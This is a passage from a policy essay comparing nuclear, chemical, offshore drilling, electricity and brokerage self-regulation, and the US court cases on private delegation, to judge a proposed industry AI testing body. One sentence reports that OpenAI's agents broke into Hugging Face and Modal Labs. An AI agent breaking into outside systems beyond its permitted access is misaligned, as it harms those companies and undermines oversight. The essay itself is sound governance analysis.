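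The safety record since then is good but hard to interpret. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the country has had no nuclear accident since the utilities created INPO. About 100 reactors running for more than 40 years make roughly 4,000 reactor-years. By a common statistical rule of thumb, that record rules out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about one per 1,300 reactor-years, or one every 13 years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

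There is also no comparison group. INPO states that every organisation licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously. The NRC tightened regulation after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience, so nobody can tell from the accident record how much of the improvement came from INPO.

Unplanned shutdowns are much more common than meltdowns, so they give better evidence. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer such shutdowns and more time at full output. The finding comes from a model rather than a comparison with plants outside INPO, but it fits the industry's incentives. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so some of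 the safety work pays for itself.

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, said that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has also used the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan for fewer NRC inspections. If operators listen to INPO partly because the NRC backs it, cutting those inspections could weaken INPO too. A government that set up a successful private testing body for AI would also be tempted to cut its own staff.

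### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most of the public, apart from people living near a plant, did not distinguish between chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade group, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care.

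King and Lenox report that all of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt the program's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures and specialist staff but set no limits on pollution. The pollution prevention code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices.

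Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

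To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

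Responsible Care had 130 participants in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the facilities. Large companies, well-known companies and those that concentrated on chemicals joined more often, as the inequality predicts for companies with a lot to lose. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business also joined more often, which is consistent with adverse selection, although these companies may also have joined because they had the most to learn.

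After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar facilities. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they do not claim that the programme made its members worse. But none of their tests showed members improving faster than non-members.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. A trade association could easily have presented the industry-wide fall as proof of success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also worry that it gave members a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer tell careful members from careless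 ones.

The study's statistical models explain only a small part of the variation in improvement, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. It measured routine emissions, not the risk of another Bhopal. Still, it is better evidence than the nuclear accident record because it has a comparison group. It counts against the idea that peer pressure and shared values are enough.

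King and Lenox argue convincingly that while a fisherman who overfishes eventually has fewer fish to catch, a chemical company that pollutes suffers only if the public notices. A trade association can therefore protect its members by improving their image instead of cleaning up their factories.

The industry later changed the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted an industry representative as saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party checks. King concludes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks and some outside force, such as the threat of government regulation, to discipline members.

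### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster used INPO as its model for reform. Oil & Gas Journal reported that the commission recommended the oil and gas industry police itself more strictly, to supplement government oversight, not replace it.

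The American Petroleum Institute (API) already wrote many of the industry's technical standards, so it was an obvious candidate to run such a programme. It was also the industry's main lobbyist. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the commission considered API a reliable standard-setter but thought its lobbying compromised that role.

The commission was referring to events that began in 1991, when API asked the federal offshore regulator to postpone action so that the institute could write its own safety standard. The regulator agreed. According to *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, an article by the campaign group Oil Change International that quotes the commission at length, API published its guidance in 1993. The guidance left out a key element of safety management and did not cover drilling rigs. The government did not announce a mandatory safety management system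 until after the 2010 disaster.

In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it within API. The centre accredits outside auditors, who check whether members' safety management systems meet its requirements, and it collects safety data so that companies can learn from one another's accidents. The outside auditors are a clear improvement on the original Responsible Care. But the centre lacks the institutional separation from lobbying that the commission wanted and, unlike INPO, it has no tie to a mutual insurer. Because the mandatory federal rules arrived at about the same time, it would be hard to tell how much the centre contributed to any later improvement in safety.

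SAFA could avoid the problem of API's double role fairly easily by having its own staff and a rule against lobbying. The 1991 episode is more worrying because regulators waited while an industry wrote its own standard, which turned out to have a gap in exactly the area where the disaster later happened. Officials who agreed to wait for SAFA could at least set a deadline and say in advance which risks its standards have to cover.

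### What a regulator adds

Three industries are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides regulation. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines a much larger sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for their own violations and report them.

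Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

The result on threats may seem surprising, since INPO depended on a powerful regulator. A plausible explanation is that a company under immediate threat makes a promise so that the threat will go away, then loses interest. Regular inspections continue after the promise, which gives the company a lasting reason to keep it.

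This is not encouraging for SAFA. Its founders came together under government pressure, but no agency regularly inspects their safety work. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody seems to have threatened the companies with a specific penalty for refusing to form a group. But the factories that Short and Toffel studied had binding pollution limits to check themselves against, while AI developers have very few comparable federal rules.

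### Would frontier developers police one another?

AI is often compared to nuclear power, but two industries can be equally dangerous and still differ in how well their companies can police one another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of research on the comparison, finds researchers fairly optimistic that domestic AI safety regulation can build on methods from nuclear power and other risky industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because both could cause a catastrophe.

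Trout thinks that frontier AI developers share the risk of an accident like Three Mile Island, but that the Frontier Model Forum, their existing joint safety organisation, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. His preferred remedy is an insurance mandate, which should be treated with some caution because he works for a company that sells AI insurance, but his description of the problem does not depend on that remedy.

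The small number of developers helps SAFA. There are three, compared with 22 members in INPO and 160 companies in Responsible Care, so they can watch one another more easily, and each has a larger stake in the industry's future.

The number of companies may grow, however, and INPO's recent experience shows that newcomers can be reluctant to join such a club. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told him that newcomers who have not seen the benefits tend to regard INPO as red tape. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join as a full member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

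Adding developers increases the danger even if they all mean well. Trout cites the unilateralist's curse, the idea that when many people can each take a harmful step alone, the one who most underestimates the harm is likely to take it. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 6% with three developers and about 33% with 20. Sharing test results would help, because a developer could learn that others had found a danger it had missed.

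Developers seem to share a reputation, though nobody knows how much. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, Sam Altman said the industry might have to pace AI development so society could adapt. An accident with many deaths would surely have a much larger effect. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan sped up the end of nuclear power in Germany.

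Yet the United States may be unwilling to shut down its AI industry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported Treasury's position as being that America cannot pause because China will not. Trout adds that the government might rescue AI companies after a disaster if it thought the economy or national security depended on them. If developers believe this, fear of a shutdown will not discipline them much. In the invented example, halving the chance that an accident leads to a shutdown would cut the value of avoided risk from 25 to 12.5.

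The government's restrictions in June 2026 fell on particular companies. When Anthropic had to take two models offline, its competitors could gain customers. Such a penalty works like *F* in the inequality, and it could discipline developers effectively if it followed from a known breach of a known standard, but the June restrictions did not follow from one.

Secrecy makes breaches harder to find. Nuclear operators can open their control rooms to engineers from another utility at little commercial risk, but an OpenAI engineer who inspected Google's training methods would learn things that Google spends billions to keep secret. SAFA would therefore need its own inspectors or independent evaluators instead of staff on loan from rivals. Outsiders also have no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, the public data King and Lenox used to discover that Responsible Care was not working.

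*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they run, reaches a similar conclusion from the technical side. It rates three of its proposed measures as blocked if developers regulate themselves without an independent certifier, because a company's assurance about its own systems means little unless a trusted outsider confirms it. Self-regulation has an advantage for only one measure, keeping a model's written reasoning readable so people can monitor it. The paper acknowledges that a consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could do better, which supports SAFA's reported plan to certify auditors.

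Competition for market share is probably the hardest problem. A developer that holds back a model for a month of tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If losing customers raised *c* from 50 to 150 in the invented example, the company would cheat even if it risked losing market access, because honesty would still be worth only 125.

Waiting costs a developer much less if every developer waits, because it loses some early sales but no customers to competitors. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) summarises an economic model in which progress by two rival firms raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. If each firm can observe the other precisely enough, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in how this problem is solved, and the two-firm model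 leaves out the many other firms in the real market.

A testing body could reduce the fear of going first. It might privately collect commitments from all its members and announce them together, or start every member's review period by the same rule. Either would require the body to know when each developer had finished a model, which raises the secrecy problem again.

Foreign and open-source developers weaken almost every term in the inequality. SAFA cannot penalise these developers, and they can take customers from members who delay a release. They can also cause the disaster that members are trying to prevent. A member's care avoids a shutdown only if nobody else triggers one, so a 50% chance that an outsider will trigger one anyway halves the value of that care.

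Nuclear operators have partly solved the problem of foreign operators through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose Atlanta centre works with plants in countries including Canada, Romania and South Africa, and with some in China. The same arrangement is harder for AI because American and Chinese developers, unlike the two countries' nuclear operators, compete for customers. A Chinese model can attract American users on the day of its release.

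Insurance could supply some of the missing discipline if developers needed it to operate. Trout notes that current AI policies cover small and medium accidents, and he recommends a legal mandate that would push developers to form a mutual insurer for catastrophic risks. He doubts that such an insurer will appear without government intervention. Insurance does not automatically make companies careful, however. Three Mile Island's owner had liability insurance from a conventional insurer before the accident.

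A condition on market access would reach more of the companies outside the body. Congress did something similar when it made electricity reliability standards mandatory. A comparable rule for AI could cover any company that sells a frontier model in the United States, including Meta or a Chinese developer, but it would have much less effect on a model that anyone can download from abroad and run on their own computers.

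## How a charter turns voluntary standards into binding ones

American power companies followed voluntary reliability standards for nearly 40 years before Congress made such standards binding. NERC, the grid's private standard-setter, wrote the standards before and after the change, so its history gives a good idea of what a statute adds to an existing private body.

### The blackout of August 2003

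Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout in the Northeast. It wrote standards for running the high-voltage grid and monitored whether companies followed them, but it could not punish those that didn't. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes NERC as relying on "reciprocity, peer pressure and the mutual self-interest" of the companies. The mutual interest was strong because utilities' lines are connected, so a failure at one company can cut off its neighbours' customers within minutes.

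On August 14, 2003, FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, lost three major power lines because it had let trees grow too close to them. Its alarm system had also failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The failure spread through parts of eight states and Ontario, home to about 50 million people, and some places had no power for four days. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

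NERC found seven breaches of its standards, four of them by FirstEnergy. For example, FirstEnergy did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line, and it did not warn neighbouring utilities. The other three breaches involved regional coordinators, which watch over the grids of several utilities. One coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, was using out-of-date data. It also lacked the authority it needed over FirstEnergy, which had not signed the coordinator's agreement with transmission owners.

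Some of NERC's standards were so vague that companies could hardly violate them. The standards had no specific requirements for trimming trees, and FirstEnergy could interpret some of them to allow unsafe practices. People at NERC and in the industry knew about the vagueness but were slow to fix it. The Task Force held the companies at least as responsible as NERC, since they drafted and voted on the standards. Audits were also inconsistent, and a company that failed one had no duty to correct the problem.

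The Task Force concluded that clear, mandatory standards might have prevented the blackout from starting. The standards needed to be clear as well as mandatory, because a fine for breaking a vague rule would not have got the trees trimmed.

Official reports had questioned voluntary compliance since 1998, and NERC itself wanted a law, but Congress did not pass one until two years after the blackout. AI developers who ask for binding rules could easily wait as long.

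### How NERC makes and enforces a standard

In August 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section requires every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage grid outside Alaska and Hawaii to follow approved reliability standards. It let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one applicant to write and enforce the standards, without naming NERC. The applicant had to be independent of the companies while giving them a fair say, and to offer public comment and fair hearings. FERC certified NERC on July 20, 2006, according to NERC, and the first 83 binding standards took effect in June 2007.

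Anyone can propose a standard. Texas RE, NERC's regional body for Texas, explains that industry then drafts the text, comments on it and votes. Voters belong to ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and small electricity users. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) gives the segments equal weight so that a large one cannot dominate. When every segment that votes has at least ten votes, the result is

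*V = (1/n) × Σ [yᵢ / (yᵢ + xᵢ)]*

Here *n* is the number of segments that vote, and *yᵢ* and *xᵢ* are the votes for and against in segment *i*. A standard passes if *V* is at least two-thirds and at least 75% of the registered voters return a ballot. In an example from NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 346 voters are in favour and 116 against, so a simple count gives 75% support. The weighted result is only 68.6%, because support is lower in several small segments than in the largest one.

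If the vote succeeds, NERC's board adopts the standard and files it with FERC, which approves it if it is fair and in the public interest. FERC has to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but not to its view of how a standard affects competition. A testing body's charter should copy this distinction, since three large developers could know more than any agency about testing models and still write a standard that suits them.

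FERC cannot rewrite a standard it dislikes. It has to send the standard back to NERC, but it can order NERC to write one on a particular subject.

NERC delegates most audits and penalties to six regional bodies. A company accused of a breach gets notice and a chance for a hearing. If the decision goes against it, NERC files the penalty with FERC, and the penalty can take effect from the 31st day after filing. The company has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, but asking does not suspend the penalty unless FERC agrees. FERC can confirm, change or cancel the penalty, and the company can then go to a federal appeals court. FERC can also penalise a company on its own initiative.

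Congress raised the maximum penalty in 2005 from $10,000 to $1 million per violation per day, according to FERC's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustments*. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lists the inflation-adjusted maximum as $1,584,648. A violation that lasts 30 days could cost a company about $47.5 million. But a penalty must be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and account for efforts to fix it, so the maximum is for extreme cases.

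A charter can bind companies only to standards that someone has written. When cold weather shut down power plants and caused deadly blackouts in Texas in February 2021, NERC had no binding standard that required generators to prepare for the cold, and one did not take effect until 2023.

### How FINRA controls brokers

Unlike NERC, FINRA decides who can enter its industry. Congress built up this power in stages. The 1938 law that let brokers' associations register with the government kept membership voluntary but allowed members to deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for almost all brokers who deal with the public.

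In 2025, FINRA had 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered representatives, the people who sell securities for them. FINRA's board proposes rules after consulting members. The SEC then publishes them for comment and decides whether to approve them, normally within 45 days and at most within 240.

FINRA examines firms on a schedule based on their risk. It cannot issue subpoenas, but its rules require members and their staff to hand over records and answer questions, and it can bar a person who refuses. A firm or person it punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court. Brokers have also challenged FINRA's powers on constitutional grounds.

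Many of FINRA's cases are small. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions December 2025* (2025) reports that Hoopoe Capital Markets accepted a censure and a $20,000 fine over findings that it had not filed documents for five private offerings of securities. Hoopoe neither admitted nor denied the findings. A fine of this size would be negligible for a frontier AI developer, but brokers also know that FINRA can put them out of business.

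FINRA rarely expels firms. FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists 730 new disciplinary actions in 2024, when it expelled four firms, or roughly one in 800 of its members. It was much harder on individuals, barring 182 and suspending 354. Very large fines are uncommon. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports that FINRA ordered ten fines of $1 million or more in 2025, down from 15 a year earlier.

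FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $74.2 million in fines for 2025. FINRA plans its operating budget as if it will collect no fines, which is a sensible safeguard because a regulator that needed the money would have a reason to look for violations.

Expulsion would be harder to use against AI developers. When FINRA expels a small broker, its customers can move to any of thousands of others. If a testing body expelled one of three leading developers, millions of people and companies could lose a product they rely on, and the government would probably step in. A threat to block a single new model is more believable because customers could keep using the old one.

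FINRA's power over individuals might transfer better. A charter could require a named executive to sign each submission to the testing body and let the oversight agency bar that person from the role for hiding a test result.

### The powers a testing body would need

Congress gave NERC and FINRA different combinations of powers.

| Power | NERC | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take part | Standards bind every company on the grid, whether or not it joins NERC | Almost every broker that deals with the public has to join |
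| Control of market access | Sanctions can limit a company's operations | A firm needs membership to do business with the public |
| Penalties | Up to $1,584,648 per violation per day | Fines, suspensions, bars and expulsion |
| Access to records | FERC's rules oblige companies to supply the information NERC needs | Members and their staff must provide records and testimony |
| Protection for people who report | None in section 215 | Federal securities law protects people who report to the SEC |

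NERC's version of the duty to take part suits AI better than compulsory membership, because Meta could reasonably object if Congress forced it to join an association its rivals founded. If the law instead covered every company that sells a frontier model in the United States, developers would have an incentive to claim that their models fell just below the threshold for a frontier model, so the oversight agency would need to settle disputes quickly.

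The law could control market access by forbidding developers to offer such a model until the testing body has finished its tests. It could apply the same rule to cloud companies that host models for paying customers. This would cover part of the open-source market, since many businesses rent computing power to run models they could download for free.

Congress could begin with a milder measure, as it did with brokers in 1938. For example, it could require federal departments to buy only models that the body had tested. This would matter mainly to developers with large government contracts.

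Fines would need a higher ceiling than NERC's, under which a developer that released a model a month early and then submitted it would owe at most about $47.5 million for one continuing violation. In the invented example in the previous section, fierce competition raised the cost of honest participation to $150 million, and avoiding a shutdown was worth $25 million to the company. Breaking the rule would cost the company the fine plus that $25 million, or $72.5 million. That is less than the cost of honest participation, so it would pay the fine and keep its customers. The European Union's AI Act addresses this problem by linking fines to company size. Developers of general-purpose models can owe up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

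The body would need a developer's records as well as its model, including internal test results, incident reports and logs of how staff used the model before release. Without them, it could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, or whether the developer had submitted the same version it planned to sell. It should also be able to demand records from companies that say the law does not apply to them, because those records may show that it does.

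Employees are sometimes the only people outside senior management who know that a company has hidden a result. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who had told only FINRA would not qualify. A charter should therefore explicitly protect employees who report to the testing body. Companies also need a reason to report their own mistakes. Power companies have one because any penalty must take account of their efforts to fix a breach.

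### A developer refuses to submit a model

Suppose a developer finishes a model at the start of March and plans to release it on April 1. The testing body's rules call for 30 days of testing before release. The developer says its own tests are enough and refuses to hand the model over.

If the body is voluntary and the developer is a member, the body can remind the developer of its promise, announce the refusal or expel it. None of these steps delays the release. When the model launches on April 1, the body can buy access like any other customer, but only to the version with safeguards switched on. If the developer never joined, the body may not hear of the model until the launch.

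Suppose the body has a charter modelled closely on NERC's. It opens a case, holds a hearing and files a penalty with the oversight agency on April 15. The penalty can take effect on May 16 at the earliest, by which time the model has been on sale for more than six weeks. Like FERC, the agency could act on its own against a company about to break the rules, but it would also have to give notice and hold a hearing first. Six weeks is too late for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

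If the charter also made testing a condition of sale, a developer could still argue that its model was below the threshold, but the body could demand the records to check, and refusing to provide them would be a separate violation. The developer could not lawfully release the model while the agency considered the dispute. If it did, the agency could ask a court to stop the sales immediately, and cloud companies would have a strong reason not to host the model.

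Delay now hurts the developer instead of the public, because a slow or understaffed testing body could keep a harmless model off the market for months. The law should set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which the developer may release the model unless the agency has found a specific reason to stop it. The developer should also be able to get a quick decision from someone other than the body that ran the tests.

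Even this charter depends on an agency willing to use its powers. If officials thought delaying an American model would help China, they could approve the model regardless of its test results or decline to go to court. A statute can make them record their reasons, which would at least make a political decision easier to spot.

### Industry votes and fast-changing models

NERC's procedure is slow, even for the power industry. In 2023 FERC ordered new standards for solar farms, wind farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through electronics and can behave unexpectedly when something goes wrong. *February 2026 NERC Updates* (Henry, 2026) lists three projects that reached FERC in November 2025 and were still under review the following February. Their project numbers date from 2020, 2021 and 2022, so the oldest took about five years to reach FERC.

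Just the last stages of developing a reliability standard take months. The *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard MOD-026-2*, from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, gives the timetable for a standard on checking computer models of power equipment. A second round of comments and voting opened on August 14, 2025, a third followed in September, and the final vote came in October. NERC's board adopted the standard on October 31, eleven weeks after the second round began. Hassabis wants to update AI tests every quarter, so under a similar process a test would be nearly due for replacement before the agency saw it.

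NERC can develop urgent standards faster. Henry reports that it planned to publish the first draft of another standard in March 2026 and file the final version by the end of August. That is quick for an electricity standard, but a frontier developer could release more than one new model in those five months.

Voting can also block a standard. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) reports that in 2024 the board twice used a special power to complete standards that the industry had failed to agree on, one for solar and similar equipment and the other for cold weather. The board had held this power for more than a decade without using it. NERC had changed its procedures in 2023 to save time, but its staff found only modest savings.

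The votes have become less representative as well. Membership of the voting body fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and the two segments for electricity users never have enough members. In NERC's worked example, neither segment casts any votes, so the formula leaves both out. A testing body that reserved a share of the vote for hospitals or consumer groups could have the same trouble, because few of these organizations can afford staff to follow technical drafts.

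NERC's board accepted another, larger set of reforms in February 2026, according to Mitchell's *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*. The reforms include choosing priorities for new standards twice a year, which would still be slow for AI.

Industry votes have benefits. The people who run power plants know which requirements are practical, and companies may obey a rule more willingly if they helped to write it. But AI has few leading developers. If three of them voted on a standard that needed a two-thirds majority, any two could block it, perhaps because their own models would fail. Developers also could not vote on the questions in a secret test without seeing them, which would end the secrecy.

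FINRA adopts its ordinary rules without a member vote. Some minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them with the SEC, which then has 60 days to suspend them. A testing body could treat new tests the same way. Its basic requirements, such as which models developers must submit and how strong their safeguards must be, would go through public comment and agency approval. Technical staff could then replace individual tests within those requirements, and the agency could suspend a bad one.

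The companies would lose some protection against mistakes, because a badly designed test could make a safe model look dangerous, and a developer that has never seen the questions cannot easily prove them wrong. The body could publish the type of test and the pass mark in advance, and let an independent expert with access to the questions review a disputed result. Such a review would take days or weeks, rather than the months needed for a new industry vote.

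## What US courts allow Congress to hand to a private body

If a testing body kept a developer's model off the market, the developer would probably sue, and it would have two main constitutional arguments. The first is private nondelegation, the doctrine that limits handing government power to private parties. The second concerns appointments and removals. People who hold significant, continuing federal power are "officers of the United States", so the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint them, and the president must have enough control over them.

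These arguments are largely mutually exclusive, because nondelegation applies to private bodies and the rules on officers apply to the government. The drafters of a charter must meet one set of rules or the other, and can choose which.

### The coal cases

In 1935 Congress tried to stabilise a coal industry suffering from ruinous competition. It let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's soft coal and the representatives of more than half its miners agree on maximum working hours that bound every other mine. Producers and miners in each district could set minimum wages in a similar way, and no official had to approve the hours or the wages.

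In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers regulate others. The Court objected to giving this power to private parties whose interests "may be and often are adverse" to those of others in the same business. It also held that Congress had no power over miners' hours and wages. It soon abandoned that second holding, but not its objection to private lawmaking.

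Congress tried again in 1937, with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices for themselves and their rivals. A federal commission could approve, reject or change the proposals, and no price was binding until the commission adopted it. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this arrangement because the producers "function subordinately" to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over them. Judges still use those phrases as the test.

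A law that made SAFA's standards binding on Meta without any official's approval would closely resemble the 1935 Act, while one that first required SAFA to submit them to an agency that could rewrite them would resemble the 1937 Act.

### The audit board and Amtrak

A body can be part of the government under constitutional law even if Congress calls it private. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act says that the PCAOB, which inspects auditors, is not a government agency. But the SEC appoints its five members, and in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes.

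The case began after the board criticised the work of a small Nevada accounting firm and opened an investigation. The SEC could remove a board member only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the same was true of the president's power to remove an SEC commissioner. The Court held, by five votes to four, that these two layers of protection left the president too little control. It struck down only the board members' protection and let the board continue operating.

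The test for whether a corporation counts as part of the government comes from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). An artist sued Amtrak, the passenger railway, for refusing his political billboard. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak, though nominally private, had to respect free speech because Congress had created it by special law to pursue government objectives and the government had kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

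Another court case involving Amtrak followed a 2008 law that required it to write punctuality standards jointly with the Federal Railroad Administration. Freight companies own most of the track that Amtrak uses, and they could face an investigation if they delayed its trains. If Amtrak and the agency disagreed, an arbitrator could decide the standards.

In 2013 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down Amtrak's power to set standards jointly with a federal agency, because it considered Amtrak a private company and the law gave it as much say as the agency. The Supreme Court set aside that ruling in 2015. It held that Amtrak was governmental for this purpose, so the limit on delegating regulatory power to private bodies did not apply. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit held that letting a self-interested company regulate its competitors for track violated due process, the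 constitutional guarantee of fair treatment, whatever the company's legal status. Two years later it removed the provision for an arbitrator to settle disputes between Amtrak and the agency. It let the rest of the law stand, since Amtrak could no longer impose a standard over the agency's objection.

A testing body dominated by three developers would have the same conflict of interest as Amtrak. Giving the body government status would not help, but an agency veto over its decisions might.

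### FINRA's power to expel

Brokers had challenged FINRA's rulemaking for decades without much success, because the SEC approves its rules and can change them. *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) instead concerned FINRA's power to expel a member. FINRA had accused Alpine, a Utah broker, of misusing customers' money and ordered it to stop. It then started a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine, alleging that the firm had disobeyed the order.

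If FINRA had expelled Alpine, the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. Brokers generally must belong to FINRA to deal with the public, so Alpine could have gone out of business before any government official looked at the case. The D.C. Circuit held that Alpine was likely to win its nondelegation claim on this point. The court barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to request review had run out, but it let the proceeding continue.

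This was a preliminary ruling about one sanction, and it left most of FINRA's powers intact. But blocking a model, like expelling a broker, may do commercial damage that a later reversal comes too late to undo.

### The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that tests racehorses for drugs, is the closest legal match for one that would test AI models. Congress recognised it in the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, which was passed to replace differing state rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. Private parties had set up the Authority as a non-profit corporation in Delaware shortly before. Fees from the racing industry pay for it (FBT Gibbons, *Off to the Races*, 2026).

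The Authority writes the rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which oversees it, publishes them for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject them. A private contractor takes blood and urine samples, sometimes without notice, and investigates and charges suspected offenders. The Authority also has some control over market access, and has stopped unregistered Texas racetracks from broadcasting their races to other states.

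The Authority's penalties can be harsh. *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026), the latest ruling by the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi (the Fifth Circuit), describes a veterinarian who had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority conceded that he had bought it long before the ban and had not tried to use it on a horse, but still fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

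Horse owners and several states challenged the Act almost from the start. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit held it unconstitutional because the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the Act, even one it thought unwise, which effectively put the private Authority in charge of the agency. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, for instance, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views.

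Congress fixed this within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, language borrowed from the securities law that governs the SEC and FINRA. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits, the only appeals courts to have considered the amended Act, all accepted its rulemaking system. The Authority still writes the first draft, and the FTC might rarely change it, but the FTC's legal power to do so was enough for the courts.

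### The split over enforcement

The same courts disagree about the Authority's power to investigate and punish. The Sixth Circuit upheld it in 2023 and the Eighth Circuit in 2024, but the Fifth Circuit struck it down in July 2024. According to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*, the Supreme Court suspended the Fifth Circuit's ruling in October 2024, so the Authority could keep operating.

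The Sixth Circuit relied on the FTC's powers to reconsider any penalty from scratch and to write rules about how the Authority enforces the Act. Such rules could forbid onerous searches, and perhaps even require the Authority to get approval before suing anyone. Because the challengers had attacked the Act on its face, they had to show that it would be unconstitutional in every application. They had not shown that if the FTC could bring enforcement under its control by issuing a rule.

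Judge Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit, answered that review of a penalty comes too late, because by then the Authority has already demanded records, searched property, brought charges and imposed a fine. Penalties take effect at once unless the administrative judge or the FTC suspends them, and a person who settles may never get an FTC decision. The Authority can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop doing something, and the Act gives the FTC no role before or after that request.

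He compared the arrangement to a town where private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and issue tickets, and the police later review the fines. Most people would say that the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit. He also said the FTC could not solve the problem with a new rule, because an agency cannot rewrite the division of labour that Congress put in a statute.

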